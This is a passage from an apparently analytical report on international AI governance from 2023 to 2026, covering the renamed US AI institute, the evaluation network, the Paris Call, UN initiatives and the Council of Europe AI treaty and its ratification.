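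The American institute survived Trump's revocation of the executive order, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes a center that would remain within NIST and keep several of the institute's functions, including making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

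Its international role changed far more. CAISI was to assess rival countries' AI systems, help secure American dominance of international AI standards, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The institute, which under Biden was supposed to help governments align their approaches, now also had to argue against rules that some of them might want.

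Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. A statement quoted by MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The Commerce Department's list of tasks supports the claim of continuity on testing, but supports Carvao's view on diplomacy, which matters more for an international framework.

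### The network since 2025

The network dropped "safety" from its name too. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. All ten members remained, and the United States still took an active part, with CAISI hosting the meeting.

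On 13 February 2026, shortly before the summit in New Delhi, NIST explained in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests and rigorous measurement methods at the summit. This position allowed agreement on how to test a model, but offered no support for common rules about what to do with the results.

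Members continued the technical work on that basis, publishing a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated testing that February. By the time they met again in Seoul, alongside a 2026 machine-learning conference, they had completed their first full guidance document. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's renamed AI Security Institute, describes the document as guidance for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's full abilities, keep records and make results comparable, a problem the 2024 joint test had exposed. The members next plan to agree practices for evaluating AI agents.

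The strongest argument for the summits is that governments which had relied on companies' own accounts of their models now have specialists who can examine them, and those specialists have kept working together through a change of government in Washington. According to the UK government, Adam Beaumont, interim director of the British institute, argued that the approach to evaluating advanced AI "has to be global too" because developers build and deploy it globally.

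An institute might follow the guidance and find that a model makes it easier to build a biological weapon, but nothing in the network's mission would oblige the developer to hold the model back, so the company would decide. Individual members, however, can write testing into their own laws, and comparable results would make those laws easier to align. The network has therefore produced testing guidance that a framework would need, but governments have not agreed on how to use it.

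### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted another meeting, where governments and companies agreed to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next day's list, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of these nine countries were among the 20 the White House consulted in 2023.

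According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Of the seven original companies, only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed.

The signatories committed to "establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. This commitment came from a different group of governments, more than three years after the White House had promised to work towards a framework. The signatories wanted to build on existing work, including the network of institutes, and agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format.

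Some of the promises are more specific than those made at Bletchley. Developers promised to have ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and both agreed to share information about serious incidents, including failures to control AI. The versions published by the Dutch government and the French president's office list "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the version released by the Prime Minister of Canada does not contain the word.

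The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call was too weak, Stanciuc reported, and the text supports that criticism. It sets no common limits on risk, and developers have to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities". For Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, the most important national authority is the American government, which had not signed.

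## Did the UN, the Global Partnership on AI or a treaty supply common rules for states?

Governments have not yet agreed on common rules for regulating AI companies. The Biden administration won unanimous support at the United Nations for a resolution that creates no legal duties. It also signed a treaty on AI and human rights, which has not taken effect because too few signatories have ratified it. These texts came closer than the G7 code or the summit declarations to the "common regulatory principles for states" that Blinken and Raimondo had described in July 2023, because they deal mainly with what governments should do. The Trump administration has since opposed a larger role for the UN. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year.

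### The General Assembly resolution

On 21 March 2024 the 193-member UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, its first resolution on AI. The United States introduced the text after talks with more than 120 countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The draft of 11 March had 55 sponsors, including 16 of the 20 countries that the White House had consulted in July 2023. The other four (India, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines) were not yet sponsors, and neither was China. China and 122 other countries eventually co-sponsored the resolution, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

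The UN General Assembly's resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is mostly about economic development. The Assembly resolved to close gaps in access to AI between and within countries, and asked states to help developing countries with technology, training and money. It also encouraged governments to develop their own ways of regulating AI, "in line with their national priorities and circumstances".

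The resolution lists many practices for governments to promote. Several resemble the American company commitments, including testing before release, ways for outsiders to report weaknesses, stronger security and labels for AI-generated content. In its firmest passage, the Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. It did not assign anyone to decide which systems those are, and the resolution excludes military AI.

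General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so a government could co-sponsor this one and change nothing at home. The resolution sets no deadlines and does not require states to report on what they have done. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, called it "just the first step". It is still the clearest example of a text for governments that came out of American work after July 2023. China also backed it, but did not join the Seoul ministerial statement two months later.

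### The Global Partnership on AI

The White House had also named the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments founded in 2020 to support research and practical projects on AI with outside experts. Blinken and Raimondo expected India to play "a critical role" through the partnership in giving developing countries a voice. India hosted the partnership's members in New Delhi in December 2023, where they adopted a ministerial declaration. At another meeting there in July 2024, they agreed to merge the partnership with the OECD's work on AI and keep its name.

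The merger joined two overlapping groups of governments but did not create a regulator. The OECD's 38 members, ten other countries and the EU have adopted its main AI text, which is a set of principles. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, Hoxtell (2025) classes such principles as soft law, with no means of enforcement. Of the four forums, the partnership was probably the least important to the pledge.

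### What the Council of Europe treaty requires

The White House did not name a treaty among its routes to an international framework in July 2023, but negotiations on one were already under way at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. The Council had started exploring the idea in 2019. The United States took part as an observer without a vote, yet Hoxtell found that American officials and the European Commission dominated the talks.

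The result, the Council's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Under its text (Council of Europe, 2024), a state that joins must make sure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights and democracy. The state must have procedures for assessing and reducing risks, and must require testing before first use "where appropriate". It must let people complain and challenge decisions when an AI system may have significantly affected their rights, and it must consider whether to ban particular uses.

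Every member of the treaty must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of all members within two years of joining. The conference can make recommendations, but the treaty creates no court or penalties. Members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

The duties are much looser outside the public sector:

- Private companies. States must "address risks and impacts" from companies that are not working for public authorities. They can apply the treaty's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which they have chosen.
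- National security. States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law.
- Defence. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.
- Research and development. The treaty does not apply to systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

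The research exemption limits how far the treaty could regulate the most advanced models. The treaty would leave much of what the White House commitments covered, such as safety testing before release, to national law, even in a state that chose to apply its principles to companies in full.

### What the United States wanted from the treaty

On 6 June 2023, six weeks before the July pledge, the Euractiv report *EU's AI ambitions at risk* described an American-led push to limit the treaty to the public sector and exclude private companies.

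Hoxtell gives several reasons for the American position. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, so officials had no national law to guide them and did not want to get ahead of one. They thought democracies could most easily agree on how governments themselves should use AI, and some saw such an agreement as useful in the competition with China. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, says that it and two other industry groups also urged Blinken not to accept binding requirements for the private sector. They were answering a letter from the advocacy group CAIDP, which opposed any exemption.

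Talks stalled in January 2024 over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if it did, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). They wanted each state to be able to opt in to that coverage. The final text was a compromise. It requires every member to take some action on private companies but allows "other appropriate measures", an option the United States had advocated, as The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* notes. PACE, the Council's assembly of national parliamentarians, called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty to companies in full.

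The administration was therefore promoting common principles for regulation while trying to keep the only binding text on AI from covering most companies. It had a reasonable case for caution, because Biden could not credibly promise other countries a law that Congress had not passed. But the United States is partly responsible for the treaty being weakest on regulating private developers, where progress was most needed to fulfill the July pledge.

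### Signature without ratification

The United States signed on 5 September 2024, the day the treaty opened for signature. A government that signs signals that it intends to join, but it does not have to carry out the treaty's duties until it ratifies. In the meantime, it is expected under international law not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The United States normally needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty.

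In late October 2026, the Council of Europe's AI treaty had 21 signatories and was not in force, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU is the only signatory to have ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The treaty also has a waiting period of more than three months, so even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

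Of the 20 countries that the White House consulted in 2023, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom have signed the treaty in their own names. The EU, which includes four more of the 20, signed as a bloc. India, Brazil, Nigeria and the other consulted countries outside Europe have mostly stayed away, as has China, which did not take part in the negotiations.

The treaty database still lists the American signature but no American declaration on private companies, which the United States could put off making until ratification. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies directly, and the EU will apply them through its AI Act. The Trump administration does not appear to have announced whether it will ratify the treaty or withdraw the signature. Ratification looks unlikely because American officials have been urging G20 members to avoid AI-specific rules.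 A later administration could still pursue ratification, though any member can leave the treaty a few months after giving notice.

### The administration's own account

In October 2024, on the first anniversary of the executive order, the White House published a list of what agencies had achieved under it. The section on American leadership abroad includes the UN resolution, the signing of the treaty, the British and South Korean summits, and the network of AI safety institutes. It leaves out the Global Partnership on AI and the G7 code of conduct, though the US influenced the code.

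The code's omission may be weak evidence of what officials thought of it, because the list covers the year after Biden signed the order and the G7 published the code on the day he signed. But a White House that wanted to show it had built an international framework could easily have included the code anyway. Officials did not claim in this section that a framework existed. They expected the network of institutes to "drive toward common or compatible safety evaluations and policies".

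The list also includes two statements about how governments should behave. One is an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 56 countries had endorsed. It covers a field that both the UN resolution and the Council of Europe treaty exclude. In the other, the 41 countries of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group that promotes human rights on the internet, committed to assess the effects of AI systems they use and to offer remedies to people harmed. Together with the treaty, these statements suggest that the administration got further on principles for governments' own use of AI than on principles for regulating the companies that develop it.

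### The UN after Biden

The UN has since set up two bodies, neither of which can impose rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about AI for all governments, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where every country can discuss what to do about the technology. At the dialogue's first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the panel presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

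The United States, which had proposed the UN's first AI resolution, now objected to the UN's involvement. In September 2025, as the UN launched the dialogue, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the scientific panel's members, but the General Assembly approved them by a large majority.

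Guterres made his most ambitious proposal on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, where he asked governments to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries would also get help putting these into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to develop the framework within a year.

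The next day Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation should mean "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where governments hold manufacturers to account. If governments agreed to this, the result would be much closer to common rules than the 2024 resolution is.

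So far, Guterres has only called for talks on the framework. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it for nearly all of the year he proposed. It is unclear whether the framework would be legally binding, although he separately asked for a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The Bridgetown summit's own Call to Action focused on investment in AI capacity in developing countries. The proposal for independent oversight of advanced models directly conflicts with the position the United States has taken at the UN and in the G7.

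### Many members or strong duties

Negotiators at the Council of Europe faced a trade-off that Hoxtell calls "depth vs. breadth". Governments tend to avoid precise and demanding duties, but the vague ones they accept more easily achieve less. The United States, the European Commission and many EU governments wanted breadth and flexibility. The Europeans could accept a looser treaty because the EU's AI Act would bind them anyway. Civil society groups warned that without enforceable rights the treaty would become little more than a declaration of principles.

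One argument for wide membership is that countries with no AI industry still bear AI's risks. They can suffer a cyberattack carried out with a foreign model, and they have little influence over rules that a few rich states write for themselves. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued in Bridgetown that small states needed a say, and that buyers should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. Another argument is that a weak agreement can become stronger. The Council of Europe designed its treaty so that governments could add further agreements on particular issues, and its earlier convention on cybercrime gained members well beyond Europe.

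Very few countries are home to companies that can build the most capable models, so strict duties on those countries would probably reduce the danger from advanced AI more than general promises from all 193 UN members. A small group of countries can also pressure outsiders if its markets are large enough. By the time of the Bridgetown summit, 18 national leaders had signed the Paris Call, and President Macron told the summit that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets.

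The treaty's record so far is a reason to be wary of weakening duties to attract members. Negotiators made large concessions on private companies and national security, but more than two years after the treaty opened for signature, no individual country had ratified it. Ratification is often slow, so this may change.

A smaller agreement would need to include the United States and probably China to cover most of the leading developers. Both countries backed the same UN text in 2024, but it required nothing of them. They would find it far harder to accept outside checks on their own companies, and without those checks neither government could be confident that the other was complying.
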